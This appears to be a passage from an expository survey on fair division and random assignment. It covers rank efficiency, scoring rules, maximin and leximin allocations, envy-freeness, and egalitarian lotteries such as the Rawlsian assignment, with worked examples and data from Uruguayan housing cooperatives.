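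The planner can reach 63% with even less information than rankings. If she asks each person only to name a favourite object, and gives each object to someone drawn at random from those who named it, everyone has at least a 63% chance of getting their favourite. Nobody can do better than their favourite, so total utility is at least 63% of the greatest possible.

The result depends on people having different favourites, so it doesn't apply to a flat with one good bedroom and two poor ones, where everyone's first choice is the same room.

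### Adding up ranks

A planner can also choose among ordinally efficient lotteries by counting how many people get their first choice, their second choice and so on. Featherstone (2011), in *A rank-based refinement of ordinal efficiency*, gives an example with five people:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Assignment X | Assignment Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e | a | e |
| 2 | a | b | b | a |
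| 3 | b | c | c | b |
| 4 | c | d | d | c |
| 5 | d | e | e | d |

Both assignments are Pareto efficient, and therefore ordinally efficient. But X gives one of the five people her first choice, while Y gives four of them theirs. Everyone else gets their second choice.

Featherstone calls a lottery *rank efficient* if no other lottery gives at least as many people, on average, one of their top k choices for every k, and more people for some k. X fails this test because of Y. Every rank-efficient lottery is ordinally efficient, because a change that improves some people's chances by stochastic dominance and worsens no one's also improves these counts.

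*What Pareto-Efficiency Adjustments Cannot Fix* (2025) shows that when n goods are assigned to n people, the average rank of the goods people receive in a Pareto-efficient assignment can be up to n/2 times the best possible average. Any Pareto-efficient assignment can be produced by letting people choose in some order, and the kth person to choose gets at worst her kth choice, so the average rank is at most (n + 1)/2. If not everyone can have her first choice, the best possible average is at least (n + 1)/n, so the ratio is at most n/2.

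Featherstone proved that a lottery is rank efficient if and only if it has the greatest total for some list of scores $v_1>v_2>\dots>v_n$, where everyone who gets her kth choice adds $v_k$. If N(k) is the expected number of people who get one of their top k choices, the total score is

$$n\,v_n+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}N(k)\,(v_k-v_{k+1}),$$

so raising any N(k) raises the total. The converse relies on McLennan's theorem about polyhedra. Rank efficiency is thus a stricter version of the welfare theorem's condition. An ordinally efficient lottery maximises total utility when each person may have her own list of values, but here one list has to serve for everyone.

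The planner still has to choose the scores. Suppose one assignment gives two people their first choice and one her third, and another gives one person her first choice and two their second. Either may be rank efficient. The better one depends on whether moving from second to first choice adds more utility than moving from third to second. Housing cooperatives in Uruguay give every step up the ranking equal weight. According to *Rawlsian Assignments* (Demeulemeester and Pereyra, 2026), the cooperatives first limit how far down anyone's ranking the assignment goes. They then score a family's kth choice among n flats as n − k and maximise the total, which is the same as minimising the average rank.

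Adding up ranks maximises total utility if the planner expects a kth choice to be worth the same to each person. That expectation can be reasonable when she knows only their rankings. It is wrong if one applicant has a sick parent in her first-choice city and finds all the others equally bad, while another would be happy in any of her top ten. Adding up ranks also gives no guidance when everyone has the same ranking, because every assignment gives one person her first choice, one her second and so on. Every lottery is then rank efficient, including the one that yields 1.45 out of 10.

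Sometimes the scores have a plain meaning. Teach for America, which places graduates in schools across the United States, wants as many of them as possible to accept their offers. If $v_k$ is the probability that a graduate accepts her $k$th choice, the total score is the expected number of acceptances. Staff used to spend about a week improving a computer's assignment by hand, often moving some teachers out of their first choice to help others. In 2011 the organisation switched to a program that maximises a total score and takes 30 seconds.

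Featherstone also reports a comparison from Harvard Business School, where 900 students ranked 11 countries for an overseas project. Random serial dictatorship and the probabilistic serial rule gave almost identical results. A rank-efficient assignment, based on scores of 100 for a first choice, 80 for a second, 50 for a third and so on down to 0.5, gave about 120 more students their first or second choice, an increase of more than 15%. This gain assumes that students would still rank the countries honestly, which they might not.

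Under every rank-efficient rule, people can sometimes gain by lying about their rankings. In Featherstone's example, four people share objects b, c, d and e. Person 1 ranks b first and e second, person 2 ranks them b, c, e, person 3 ranks them c, d, e, and person 4 ranks d first and b second. The only rank-efficient assignment gives person 1 her second choice, e, and everyone else their first. If person 1 claims to rank e last, behind c and d, the only rank-efficient assignment gives her b, her true first choice.

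### Preferring lotteries that are optimal more often

Doğan and colleagues compare lotteries without choosing any scores. They prefer the lottery that is optimal for a larger set of the utilities that fit the rankings. If both lotteries are ordinally efficient and the rankings are strict, this is the one that rules out some of the person-object pairs the other allows and allows no new ones. By this standard, the probabilistic serial rule never ranks below random serial dictatorship, because random serial dictatorship gives each person a chance of every object she could get in any efficient assignment.

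A planner who applied the criterion alone would never use a lottery. Aziz (2015) gives a short proof in *Characterizing SW-Efficiency in the Social Choice Domain*. Suppose a lottery could produce either of two Pareto-efficient assignments, M and M′. Whenever the lottery has the greatest expected total utility, so do all its possible outcomes, including M. Now choose utilities at which anyone who prefers M to another assignment does so by a wide margin, and anyone who prefers the other assignment does so by a tiny one. M then has a greater total than M′, so the lottery's expected total is lower than M's. When rankings are strict, the only assignments that meet the criterion are Pareto-efficient ones chosen with certainty. Doğan and colleagues conclude that a planner who needs a lottery for fairness should use as little randomness as fairness allows.

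The criterion assumes nothing about how strong people's preferences are, but it doesn't measure how much total utility a lottery loses when it isn't optimal. Suppose a hundred people rank a hundred objects alike, and the planner gives the top object to person 1, the next to person 2, and so on. By the criterion, this assignment is better than equal chances, which maximize total utility only when all assignments have the same total. But suppose person 1 values only the top object, and everyone else values only the objects ranked above the one she receives. Each valued object is worth about 1 to the person who values it. The planner's assignment then yields a total of about 1, equal chances yield about 49.5, and the best assignment yields about 99. A planner who worries about large losses should prefer equal chances here.

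### Scores for bundles

Rank scores can also stand in for utilities when people receive several items. *Hybrid Mechanisms* (2013) notes that rank-efficient rules are the counterpart of *positional scoring rules* in voting, which award points to a candidate according to her place on each ballot. Baumeister, Bouveret and colleagues, in *Axiomatic and Computational Aspects of Scoring Allocation Rules for Indivisible Goods*, do the same for bundles by adding up the scores of the items in them. For four items, their scores might be:

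| Scoring | Scores from first to last | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 4, 3, 2, 1 | each step down the ranking costs the same |
| Lexicographic | 8, 4, 2, 1 | an item is worth more than all lower-ranked items together |
| Quasi-indifference | 1.004, 1.003, 1.002, 1.001 | the number of items matters far more than which ones |
| 2-approval | 1, 1, 0, 0 | only the top two items have any value |

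Baumeister and colleagues accept that the scores may not be close to people's real utilities so that they need to ask only for rankings.

If the planner maximises the total score and may give people any number of items, each of the first three lists gives every item to whoever ranks it highest. The choice of list matters if everyone must receive the same number of items, or if the planner maximises the worst-off person's score instead of the total. Approval scores can lead to waste. If only first choices score a point, Alice and George both score y and z at 0, so the planner may give z to Alice and y to George, even though both would gain by swapping.

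Giving each item to whoever ranks it highest can still lose a lot of utility. Based on the scores, Alice gets y, George gets z, and x can go to either. Suppose each spreads 100 points over the items. Alice gives 90 to x, 6 to y and 4 to z, while George gives 35 to x, 33 to z and 32 to y. The total utility is then 129 if Alice gets x and 74 if George does. The greatest possible total is 155, with x going to Alice and both y and z to George. This allocation doesn't have the highest score because Alice's 6 points for y count the same as George's 33 for z.

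## Is an allocation that does best by the worst-off person Pareto efficient?

A planner who maximises total utility or a total score may leave somebody with nothing. If she cares most about the worst-off person, she can choose an allocation whose lowest utility is as high as possible, called a *maximin optimum*. Economists link this idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society does as much as it can for its worst-off members. If several allocations tie, she can compare their second-lowest utilities, then their third-lowest, and so on, to reach a *leximin optimum*.

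A maximin optimum need not be Pareto efficient, but at least one always is, because every leximin optimum is both maximin and Pareto efficient.

### A maximin optimum that wastes utility

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo divide three items.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

If anyone gets two items, somebody else gets none, so the minimum is above zero only if each person gets one. Cleo's utility is then at most 1, which she reaches only with c. The highest possible minimum is therefore 1, and two allocations achieve it. Giving a to Ada and b to Ben yields (5, 5, 1), while giving b to Ada and a to Ben yields (2, 2, 1). Both are maximin optima because Cleo's utility of 1 is the minimum in each, but Ada and Ben each get 3 points more in the first.

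Cleo's values add up to much less than the others', but the same thing can happen when everyone's values have the same total. *An Algorithm for the Proportional Division of Indivisible Items* (Brams, Kilgour and Klamler, 2014) gives an example in which three people value three items at 40, 35 and 25, at 35, 40 and 25, and at 40, 25 and 35. The highest possible minimum is 35, and both (40, 40, 35) and (35, 35, 35) reach it. A planner who broke the tie in favour of equality would choose the second allocation, which is inefficient.

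A maximin optimum can even leave everyone without anything they want. Bei and colleagues consider cases like this: Ada and Ben want only a lamp, Cleo wants only a hat, and nobody wants the umbrella. Ada or Ben must go without the lamp, so the minimum is always zero and every allocation is a maximin optimum. One such allocation gives the hat to Ada, the umbrella to Ben and the lamp to Cleo, for a total of zero. The same problem arises whenever there are fewer items than people.

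### Why a leximin optimum is always efficient

Suppose allocation B Pareto dominates allocation A, and list the utilities in each from lowest to highest. Let t be the kth-lowest utility in B, so at least k people have t or less in B. Nobody is worse off in B than in A, so those people also have t or less in A, and the kth-lowest utility in A is at most t. This holds for every k, so no entry in B's list is lower than the corresponding entry in A's. Someone is better off in B, so B's list has a greater sum and at least one of its entries is higher. At the first place where the lists differ, B's entry is higher, so A is not a leximin optimum.

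In the first example, the sorted list rises from (1, 2, 2) to (1, 5, 5). The first entries are equal, so a planner has to compare the second entries to find the better allocation.

With finitely many allocations, a leximin optimum always exists. A planner who has a maximin optimum can also reach an efficient one through Pareto improvements, which never lower the minimum. If each person's utility is the same in every maximin optimum, all the maximin optima are efficient.

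### Alice and George's choice

The four allocations that do best by one standard or the other are all Pareto efficient.

| Alice gets | George gets | Utilities | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y, z | (3, 3) | 6 | 3 |
| y, z | x | (3, 3) | 6 | 3 |
| x, y | z | (5, 2) | 7 | 2 |
| y | x, z | (2, 5) | 7 | 2 |

An egalitarian planner picks (3, 3) and a utilitarian one picks (5, 2) or (2, 5). The egalitarian choice does not maximise any weighted total, since a coin toss between the other two gives both people more in expectation. Brams and colleagues give this example in *Paradoxes of Fair Division* and say that the division with the highest minimum score is generally fairer when the two standards conflict.

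The comparison uses scores because a simpler test, the rank of the worst item anyone receives, fails when people get different numbers of items. Suppose one person ranks four items 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1, with scores running from 4 points for a first choice to 1 for a last choice. If the first person gets 1, 2 and 3 and the second gets only 4, nobody receives a last choice, but their scores are 9 and 2. Giving 1 and 3 to the first and 2 and 4 to the second yields 6 each.

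Maximizing the minimum rank score can also leave the worst-off person with less true utility than necessary. Suppose Ada and Ben both rank five items in the order 1 to 5. Ada's true values are 60, 14, 12, 8 and 6, and Ben's are 40, 20, 17, 13 and 10. If Ada gets item 1 and Ben gets the rest, each has a utility of 60, which is the best possible minimum. With rank scores of 5 down to 1, however, this division gives Ada 5 and Ben 10. The highest possible minimum score is 7, reached for example when one person gets items 1 and 4 and the other gets the rest. In every division that reaches it, someone's true utility is 47 or less.

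### When the standards agree, and how far apart they can be

Sometimes the same division is best by both standards. In another example from *Paradoxes of Fair Division*, three people rank nine items, with a first choice scoring 9 points and a last choice scoring 1.

| Person | Ranking | Receives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2 | 17 |
| B | 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 5, 7 | 17 |
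| C | 4, 1, 2, 3, 6, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 4, 6, 8, 9 | 17 |

Every item goes to someone who scores it highest, so the total of 51 is the greatest possible. No division can have a minimum above 17, because that would require a total above 51. Whenever a division splits the greatest possible total equally, no other division has a higher minimum.

If the planner insisted on three items each, the best she could do would be 18, 17 and 16. Such a rule can take much more than a point from the worst-off person. *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Celine, Dzulfikar and Koswara, 2024) proves that requiring people's numbers of items to differ by at most one can reduce the highest value achievable for the worst-off of n people to almost 1/n of what it was, but never below 1/n.

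Brams and colleagues also report that the greatest total score and the highest minimum score can lie arbitrarily far apart. For example, Ada ranks ten items from 1 to 10, and Ben ranks them in the same order except that he puts item 10 first. Ada ranks each of the other nine items one place higher than Ben does, so the total is greatest when she gets those nine and he gets item 10, for scores of 54 and 10. If he also gets items 1, 2 and 7, the scores are 31 and 30, and the total falls only from 64 to 61. With a hundred items ranked in the same pattern, Ben gets 100 points when the total is greatest, though both could have had 2,560.

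The conflict can occur in either direction when people's numbers are real utilities. In these two cases, each person has 100 points to divide among three items. The first case uses a construction by Bei and colleagues, and the second uses one by Celine and colleagues.

| Ada's values | Ben's values | Greatest total | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 50, 1, 49 | (99, 49) | (50, 50) |
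| 50, 50, 0 | 49, 49, 2 | (100, 2) | (50, 51) |

In the first case, an egalitarian planner gives up 48 points of total utility to raise the minimum by one point. In the second, a utilitarian planner lowers the minimum from 50 to 2 to raise total utility by one point.

When two people's values for the goods each sum to 1, Bei and colleagues show that a maximin optimum always keeps at least two thirds of the greatest possible total. Suppose a maximin optimum gives one person x and the other y, where x is the lower. If they swapped bundles, they would have 1 − x and 1 − y. The lower of these, 1 − y, can't exceed x, so x + y is at least 1. It is also at least 2x, because y is at least x. In any allocation, one person has at most x and the other at most 1, so the greatest total is at most 1 + x. This is never more than one and a half times the larger of 1 and 2x, which gives the two-thirds bound.

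The utilitarian choice gives no such guarantee for the minimum, as the second case shows. Maximising the product of utilities is a compromise that gives the worse-off person at least half the best possible minimum. This is because the greatest product is at least x/2, since y is at least 1/2, and nobody's utility exceeds 1. Celine and colleagues show that this guarantee does not hold for three or more people.

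Leximin can greatly reduce total value in large groups. Suppose 101 people divide 101 items. Person 1 values only item 1. Every other person k values item k − 1 at 0.9999 and item k at 0.0001. If persons 2 to 101 all get their preferred items, the total is almost 100 and person 1 gets nothing she values. To give everyone something she values, the planner must give item 1 to person 1, item 2 to person 2, and so on. The minimum value rises from 0 to 0.0001, person 1 gains 1, and the total falls to 1.01.

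The total utility at a leximin optimum can't fall below 1, however. If it did, every person would value some bundle more than its owner did, because each person's values for all the bundles sum to 1. Going from each person to the owner of such a bundle would eventually lead to a cycle. If everyone in the cycle took the next person's bundle, each of those bundles would be worth more to its new owner than to its old one. Some people might lose, but the sorted list of utilities would improve, which is impossible at a leximin optimum.

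### What lotteries change

A lottery removes the conflict for Alice and George. The coin toss that gives each an expected utility of 3.5 is best by both standards, because no lottery has a total expected utility above 7.

Lotteries can also create a conflict between maximizing the total and maximizing the minimum. Suppose Ada values a piano at 12 and a desk at 0, while Ben values each at 6. Without lotteries, giving Ada the piano and Ben the desk yields (12, 6), which has both the greatest total and the highest minimum. If Ben gets the desk and a one-third chance of the piano, and Ada gets the other two-thirds chance, each expects 8. No lottery has a higher minimum, because if Ada's chance of the piano is q, she expects 12q and Ben expects 12 − 6q, so one of them expects less than 8 at any other value of q. This egalitarian lottery has a total of 16, compared with 18 at the utilitarian optimum.

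The lottery that gives both people an expected utility of 8 does maximise a weighted total. If Ben's utility counts twice, the total is 12q + 2(12 − 6q) = 24 for every q. The same holds for any leximin optimum among lotteries. The sorted-list proof applies to expected utilities, so the optimum is ex ante efficient, and every ex ante efficient lottery maximises a weighted total with positive weights.

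The planner must also decide whether to equalise people's expectations or what they end up with. Ada goes home with nothing one time in three under the egalitarian lottery. If the planner applies maximin to final outcomes instead, she chooses (3, 3) for Alice and George over the coin toss. That choice makes sense only if she thinks that sparing one of them a utility of 2 matters more than the half point each of them expects to gain. (Planners who have only rankings need another definition of an egalitarian lottery, based on people's chances.)

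### Comparing people

A utilitarian has to compare one person's units with another's, and maximin also requires comparisons between people, because the planner has to know who is worse off. We can see this by changing George's numbers without changing his preferences.

| Change to George's utilities | Greatest total | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|
| none | (5, 2) or (2, 5) | (3, 3) |
| multiplied by 3 | (0, 18) | (5, 6) |
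| divided by 3 | (6, 0) | (2, 5/3) |
| 2 added in every allocation | (5, 4) or (2, 7) | (5, 4) |

When George's values are tripled, a utilitarian planner gives him everything, but an egalitarian planner gives him only z because he looks easy to satisfy. He therefore has a reason to understate his values to an egalitarian planner.

Adding a constant to one person's utility can change an egalitarian planner's choice but not a utilitarian's. Suppose George already owns a bicycle worth 2 to him. If the egalitarian planner counts it, Alice gets x as well as y. Giving everyone the same number of points prevents George from gaining by rescaling his values, but the planner must still decide whether to count the bicycle.

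An egalitarian planner needs to compare people's levels of utility but not their gains and losses, the reverse of a utilitarian. If we square everyone's utility in every allocation, (3, 3) becomes (9, 9) and still has the highest minimum, because squaring keeps non-negative numbers in the same order. But the greatest total is now 36, from giving one person all three items.

### Two people who score the items

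Brams, Kilgour and Klamler (2021), in *Two-Person Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, consider two people who each spread the same number of points over the items. They show that if an envy-free allocation exists, some allocation is envy-free, Pareto efficient and a maximin optimum.

With two people, an allocation is envy-free exactly when each person has at least half of her own points. If that is possible, the highest minimum is at least half, so every maximin optimum is envy-free, and we already know that one of them is efficient. The proof in the paper is different. It starts from an envy-free allocation and makes Pareto improvements until none remains, but this doesn't always lead to a maximin optimum, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Ada gives four items 9, 4, 3 and 2 points, and Ben gives them 7, 1, 1 and 9. All three of these allocations are envy-free:

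| Ada gets | Ben gets | Points | Pareto efficient? | Maximin optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, d | (9, 11) | yes | no |
| a, c | b, d | (12, 10) | no | yes |
| a, b | c, d | (13, 10) | yes | yes |

The allocation worth (9, 11) allows no Pareto improvement, but its minimum is 9 and not 10.

An allocation with all three properties need not have the greatest total or the greatest product. Suppose Ada gives the items 9, 4, 4 and 1 points and Ben gives them 7, 1, 2 and 8. The allocation with all three properties yields (13, 10). Moving c to Ada yields (17, 8), which has a greater total and a greater product, but Ben now has less than half his points and envies her. If Ben's points are 4, 3, 3 and 8 instead, the same two allocations yield (13, 11) and (17, 8), so moving c still raises the total but lowers the product.

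Often no envy-free allocation exists, for example when both people value a house more than everything else combined. Brams and colleagues look instead for an allocation that is *envy-free up to any item*, meaning that if one person envies the other, removing any single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. Suppose Ada gives a house, a car and a piano 6, 3 and 2 points, and Ben gives them 6, 4 and 1. Giving Ada the house and the piano and Ben the car yields (8, 4), which has both the greatest total and the greatest product. But Ben would still envy Ada if the piano were removed from her bundle. The maximin optima give one person the house and the other the car and the piano, for (6, 5) or (5, 6), and both are envy-free up to any item.

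The paper conjectures that when no envy-free allocation exists and nobody gives an item zero points, every maximin optimum is envy-free up to any item. The conjecture is true. Suppose Ada envies Ben in a maximin optimum, so she has x points, less than half of her total. Ben has at least half of his points, because otherwise both would gain by swapping bundles, so x is the minimum. Now suppose she would envy him even without some item s, meaning the rest of his bundle is worth more than x to her. Give her s, which takes her above x. If Ben still has more than x, the minimum has risen. If he has x or less, let them swap bundles. Ben then has more than half of his points, and Ada has the rest of his old bundle, which is worth more than x to her, so the minimum has again risen. The minimum can't rise above its value at a maximin optimum, so there is no such item.

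The argument can fail when someone gives an item zero points, because receiving s might not raise Ada's utility. Suppose Ada gives items a, b and c 5, 1 and 1 points, and Ben gives them 4, 3 and 0. The highest possible minimum utility is 3. If Ada gets only a and Ben gets the rest, her utility is 5 and his is 3. This allocation is envy-free up to any item, but giving Ada c as well would raise her utility to 6 without lowering Ben's. Ben would then envy Ada even if c were removed from her share, because he values a at 4 and b at only 3. So no allocation here is at once efficient, maximin and envy-free up to any item. Brams and colleagues don't automatically give c to Ada, because Ben may want it and have given it no points only so that he could put more on the other items.

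## Can a lottery be both ordinally efficient and egalitarian?

Yes, and more than one method does this. A planner who has only rankings can't tell who has the lowest expected utility, but she can see how likely each person is to get her last choice, or one of her last two, and improve the worst of these chances first. Carrying this through to the end produces an ordinally efficient lottery. The methods differ in which chances they improve first, and so in whom they protect. As before, each person gets one object and nobody is indifferent between two objects.

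### Starting with the last choice

Demeulemeester and Pereyra define the *Rawlsian assignment*, which is usually a lottery. The planner first minimizes the largest chance that anyone has of getting her last choice. She then minimizes the second-largest such chance, and so on through all the people. Next she does the same with people's chances of getting one of their last two choices, then one of their last three, and so on, always keeping the results of the earlier stages.

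Formally, let $b_i(k)$ be person i's chance of getting her kth choice or worse. The planner sorts $b_1(n),\dots,b_n(n)$ from highest to lowest, appends the sorted list for n − 1, then the one for n − 2, and so on. Of two lotteries, the better one has the lower number at the first place where their combined lists differ.

Suppose again that persons 1 and 2 rank three objects in the order a, b, c, while person 3 ranks them b, c, a. Only person 3 does not rank c last, so the planner gives it to her for certain. Persons 1 and 2 divide a and b. If person 1 gets b with probability q, person 2 gets it with probability 1 − q. The larger of these probabilities is smallest when q is 1/2, so they toss a coin.

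| | Persons 1 and 2: chances of a, b, c | Person 3: chances of a, b, c | Chances of a last choice, sorted | Chances of one of the last two, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic serial rule | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 |
| Rawlsian assignment | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

Persons 1 and 2 are better off than under the probabilistic serial rule, but person 3 is worse off because she loses a two-thirds chance of her favourite.

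The Rawlsian assignment gives each person her favourite object if all the favourites differ, and an equal chance of each object if everyone has the same ranking. Somebody risks getting her last choice only if everyone ranks the same object last. Otherwise, anyone holding her last choice can swap with somebody who doesn't rank that object last, and neither will then have her last choice.

There is only one Rawlsian assignment. Suppose two different lotteries, P and Q, were both best. Their long lists would be identical, although the same number might belong to different people. Consider the first stage at which someone's chance differs between P and Q, and let t be the highest chance at that stage that belongs to different people in the two lotteries. If a fair coin toss decides between P and Q, the earlier stages and the chances above t don't change. But a person has a chance of exactly t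 under the coin toss only if she had it in both P and Q, so fewer people have it than in either lottery, and nobody else reaches t. The coin toss is therefore better than both P and Q, so they can't have been best. The proof works only if lotteries are allowed, because with deterministic assignments alone, giving a to person 1 and b to person 2 would tie with the reverse.

The proof that the Rawlsian assignment is ordinally efficient is shorter. If Q weakly stochastically dominates P for everyone and strictly for someone, then for every k, nobody is more likely under Q than under P to get her kth choice or worse, and for some k, somebody is less likely to. Lowering some of these probabilities and raising none improves the sorted lists, so P is not the Rawlsian assignment. The argument works for any order of the stages. A planner who began with first choices would also reach a single, ordinally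 efficient lottery, though usually a different one.

A computer can find the Rawlsian assignment with linear programs. The first finds the lowest cap that can hold for everyone's chance of getting their last choice. Then, for each person, another program checks whether her chance could fall below the cap without anyone else's rising above it. If it couldn't, the computer fixes her chance at the cap. It repeats both steps for the remaining people, and for each later stage. With 42 people, this takes at most 37,926 programs.

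### The probabilistic serial rule is egalitarian too

Let $t_i(k)$ be person i's chance of getting one of her top k objects. Bogomolnaia (2015) proved in *Random assignment* that the probabilistic serial rule produces the only lottery that is leximin-best over all n² of these chances, where n is the number of people.

The eating procedure shows why. Everyone eats her best remaining object at a rate of one object per minute, so $t_i(k)$ is also the time at which the last of her top k objects runs out. Suppose some lottery Q has a sorted collection at least as good, and let s be the time at which the first object runs out. Every $t_i(k)$ under the probabilistic serial rule is at least s, so the same must hold under Q. The people who ate that first object all rank it first and ate s each, so Q gives each of them at least s of it. Since their shares of s add up to one, Q must give each of them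 exactly s and nobody else any.

The same reasoning covers the next object to run out, at time s′. The two lotteries give the same shares of everything that ran out earlier, so Q's remaining numbers must all be at least s′. If someone ate some of this object, everything she prefers to it had already run out, and Q gives her the same amounts of those objects. To reach s′, she therefore needs at least as much of this object as she ate. The shares eaten again add up to one, so Q must give the same shares. Repeating this for each remaining object shows that Q is the probabilistic serial lottery.

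In the three-person example, the sorted numbers under the probabilistic serial rule begin 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, while those under the Rawlsian assignment begin with 0, person 3's chance of her favourite. Each lottery is leximin-best on its own list. The Rawlsian assignment is chosen by comparing everyone's chances of a last choice first, while the probabilistic serial rule raises the lowest number in the whole collection, which is often somebody's chance of a first choice. Which is more egalitarian depends on whether the planner thinks it worse to have no hope of a first choice or some risk of a last one, and that can't be determined from people's rankings.

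In *The most ordinally egalitarian of random voting rules* (2018), Bogomolnaia extended the result to lotteries over outcomes that a whole group shares. *The Vigilant Eating Rule* (2020) extends it to problems with constraints, as long as any mixture of two permitted lotteries is also permitted.

### Even-handedness

In *Egalitarian random assignment*, Duddy (2025) argues that a planner who insists on envy-freeness may have to give up fairness. He compares people directly, calling someone *least advantaged* in a lottery if, for every k, her chance of getting one of her k favorite objects is no higher than anyone else's chance of getting one of theirs. A lottery is *even-handed* if no other lottery makes a person better off by stochastic dominance and still leaves her least advantaged.

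The probabilistic serial rule fails this test in the three-person example. Suppose the planner changes persons 1 and 2's chances of a, b and c to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and person 3's to 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Persons 1 and 2 gain, because their chance of getting c, their last choice, falls from 1/3 to 1/4. After the change, everyone has a 1/2 chance of their first choice, but person 3 is certain to get one of their top two choices, while persons 1 and 2 each have a 3/4 chance. So the original lottery left the two worst-off people with less in order to benefit someone who would have been ahead of them anyway.

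Duddy proposes three rules that are both even-handed and ordinally efficient. The *positive equality* rule raises the lowest chance that anyone has of a first choice, then the lowest chance of a top-two choice, and so on, before it turns to the second-lowest chances. It produces the lottery just described. The *prudent equality* rule starts from the other end, lowering the largest risk of a last choice, then the largest risk of a bottom-two choice, and so on. Here it gives the Rawlsian assignment, but the two don't always coincide, because the rule turns to bottom-two choices before it considers the second-largest risk of a last choice. Duddy gives a case where the Rawlsian assignment isn't even-handed.

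### Egalitarian at some utilities, but not at all of them

Demeulemeester and Pereyra show that every ordinally efficient lottery P is a maximin optimum at some utilities that fit the rankings. By the welfare theorem, P has the greatest total expected utility at some fitting utilities. Subtracting each person's expected utility under P from all her utilities changes no one's ranking and lowers every lottery's total by the same amount, so P still has the greatest total. Everyone now expects exactly 0 under P, so that total is 0. A lottery with a higher minimum would give everyone more than 0, so its total would be above 0, contradicting that P's total is the greatest. P is also a leximin optimum, because a lottery that did better by leximin would give no one less than 0 and someone more, so its total would also be above 0.

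For the Rawlsian assignment in the three-person example, the price construction gives persons 1 and 2 values of 3, 2 and 0 for a, b and c, and gives person 3 values of 1.5, 1 and 0 for b, c and a. Persons 1 and 2 each expect 2.5, and person 3 expects 1. If we add 1.5 to each of person 3's values, everyone expects 2.5. The total of 7.5 is the greatest possible, so no lottery can give everyone more.

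The converse also holds for leximin. A leximin optimum at some fitting utilities is ex ante efficient at those utilities, and therefore ordinally efficient.

Being a leximin optimum at some utilities is a weak requirement for a lottery. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo all rank three objects alike, and the planner gives Ada the best, Ben the next and Cleo the worst, all for certain. This assignment is ordinally efficient, so it is a leximin optimum at some utilities, namely ones at which Cleo is as happy with her last choice as Ada is with her first. The rankings can't rule out those utilities because they don't show how well off one person is compared with another.

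A lottery that is a maximin optimum at every set of utilities fitting people's preferences may not exist. When Ada and Ben share a favourite and Ada's utilities are so low that she is worst off whatever happens, maximin gives her the favourite for certain. If Ben's utilities are that low instead, maximin gives it to him for certain, and no lottery can do both.

Putting everyone on one scale doesn't remove the problem. Suppose persons 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c and person 3 ranks them b, a, c. Everyone values her first choice at 1, her second at v and her last at 0. The planner should never give person 3 any of a, because she could trade it for some of persons 1 and 2's b and all three would gain. If persons 1 and 2 each have a 1/2 chance of a and a chance α of c, person 3 has a chance 2α of b, and the minimum is highest when

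$$\tfrac12+\left(\tfrac12-\alpha\right)v=2\alpha,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=\frac{1+v}{4+2v}.$$

If v is 0.5, then α is 0.3 and everyone expects 0.6. As v rises from 0 towards 1, α rises from 1/4 towards 1/3, so no single lottery is maximin for every v. Demeulemeester and Pereyra conclude that no rule that gives people with the same ranking the same lottery can be maximin for all utilities that fit the rankings. Treating persons 1 and 2 differently wouldn't help in this example, because averaging their two lotteries would leave the minimum no lower and person 3's chances unchanged, and person 3's chances have to vary with v. The Rawlsian assignment gives everyone a 1/3 chance of c, which is the limit as a second choice becomes almost as good as a first.

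Demeulemeester and Pereyra also use leximin to object to two of Duddy's rules. Under both positive and prudent equality, a person can sometimes change her report so that her own lottery stays the same but someone else's improves by stochastic dominance. This never happens under the Rawlsian assignment or the probabilistic serial rule. After such a change, the other people have the same preferences as before and divide the same leftover chances, so a planner choosing a leximin optimum at fixed utilities would give them the same expected utilities both times. Each of the two lotteries is a leximin optimum at some utilities, but no single set of utilities for the others makes both optimal.

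### Housing cooperatives in Uruguay

In a Uruguayan housing cooperative, families help construct a building and then divide the flats without using prices. The regulations call for a random draw unless the families unanimously agree on another procedure. Cooperatives used to draw from all possible assignments, ignoring preferences. Engineers at the country's public university then designed the current rule, MTAV, which first limits the worst rank any family gives its assigned flat and then considers the sum of the ranks.

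Demeulemeester and Pereyra computed the result of each rule from the rankings submitted by 408 families in 24 cooperatives. The cooperatives had between 4 and 42 families, and the flats within each had the same number of rooms. Under the probabilistic serial rule, at least one family had some chance of getting its last choice in all but two cooperatives. Under the Rawlsian rule this happened in only three, where every family ranked the same flat last and someone had to take it. In the other 21, the worst flat that any family could get was, on average, 48% of the way down its list.

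The Rawlsian rule was bound to win that comparison because it is designed to minimise the worst rank. The comparison also counts a tiny chance of a last choice against the probabilistic serial rule as much as a large one. But not all the risks were tiny. In a cooperative of 39 families, the Rawlsian rule gave every family its 14th choice or better, while about 8 families could expect their 15th choice or worse under the probabilistic serial rule. However, fewer families got their first choice under the Rawlsian rule.

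Comparing each family's two lotteries by stochastic dominance is a fairer test, since neither rule aims to win it.

| Family's lottery is | Families |
|---|---|
| better under the Rawlsian rule | 125 |
| better under the probabilistic serial rule | 25 |
| the same under both | 9 |
| impossible to compare from rankings | 249 |

Families better off under the Rawlsian rule gained about 3.3 places in average rank, and those better off under the probabilistic serial rule gained about 3.7, but the first group was far larger. The losses from the Rawlsian rule were concentrated. In 17 of the cooperatives exactly one family was clearly worse off under it, and in the largest of these that family lost about 22 places. That family was probably in person 3's position, minding an unpopular flat less than its neighbours did. Without utilities, nobody can tell whether the gains outweigh such losses.

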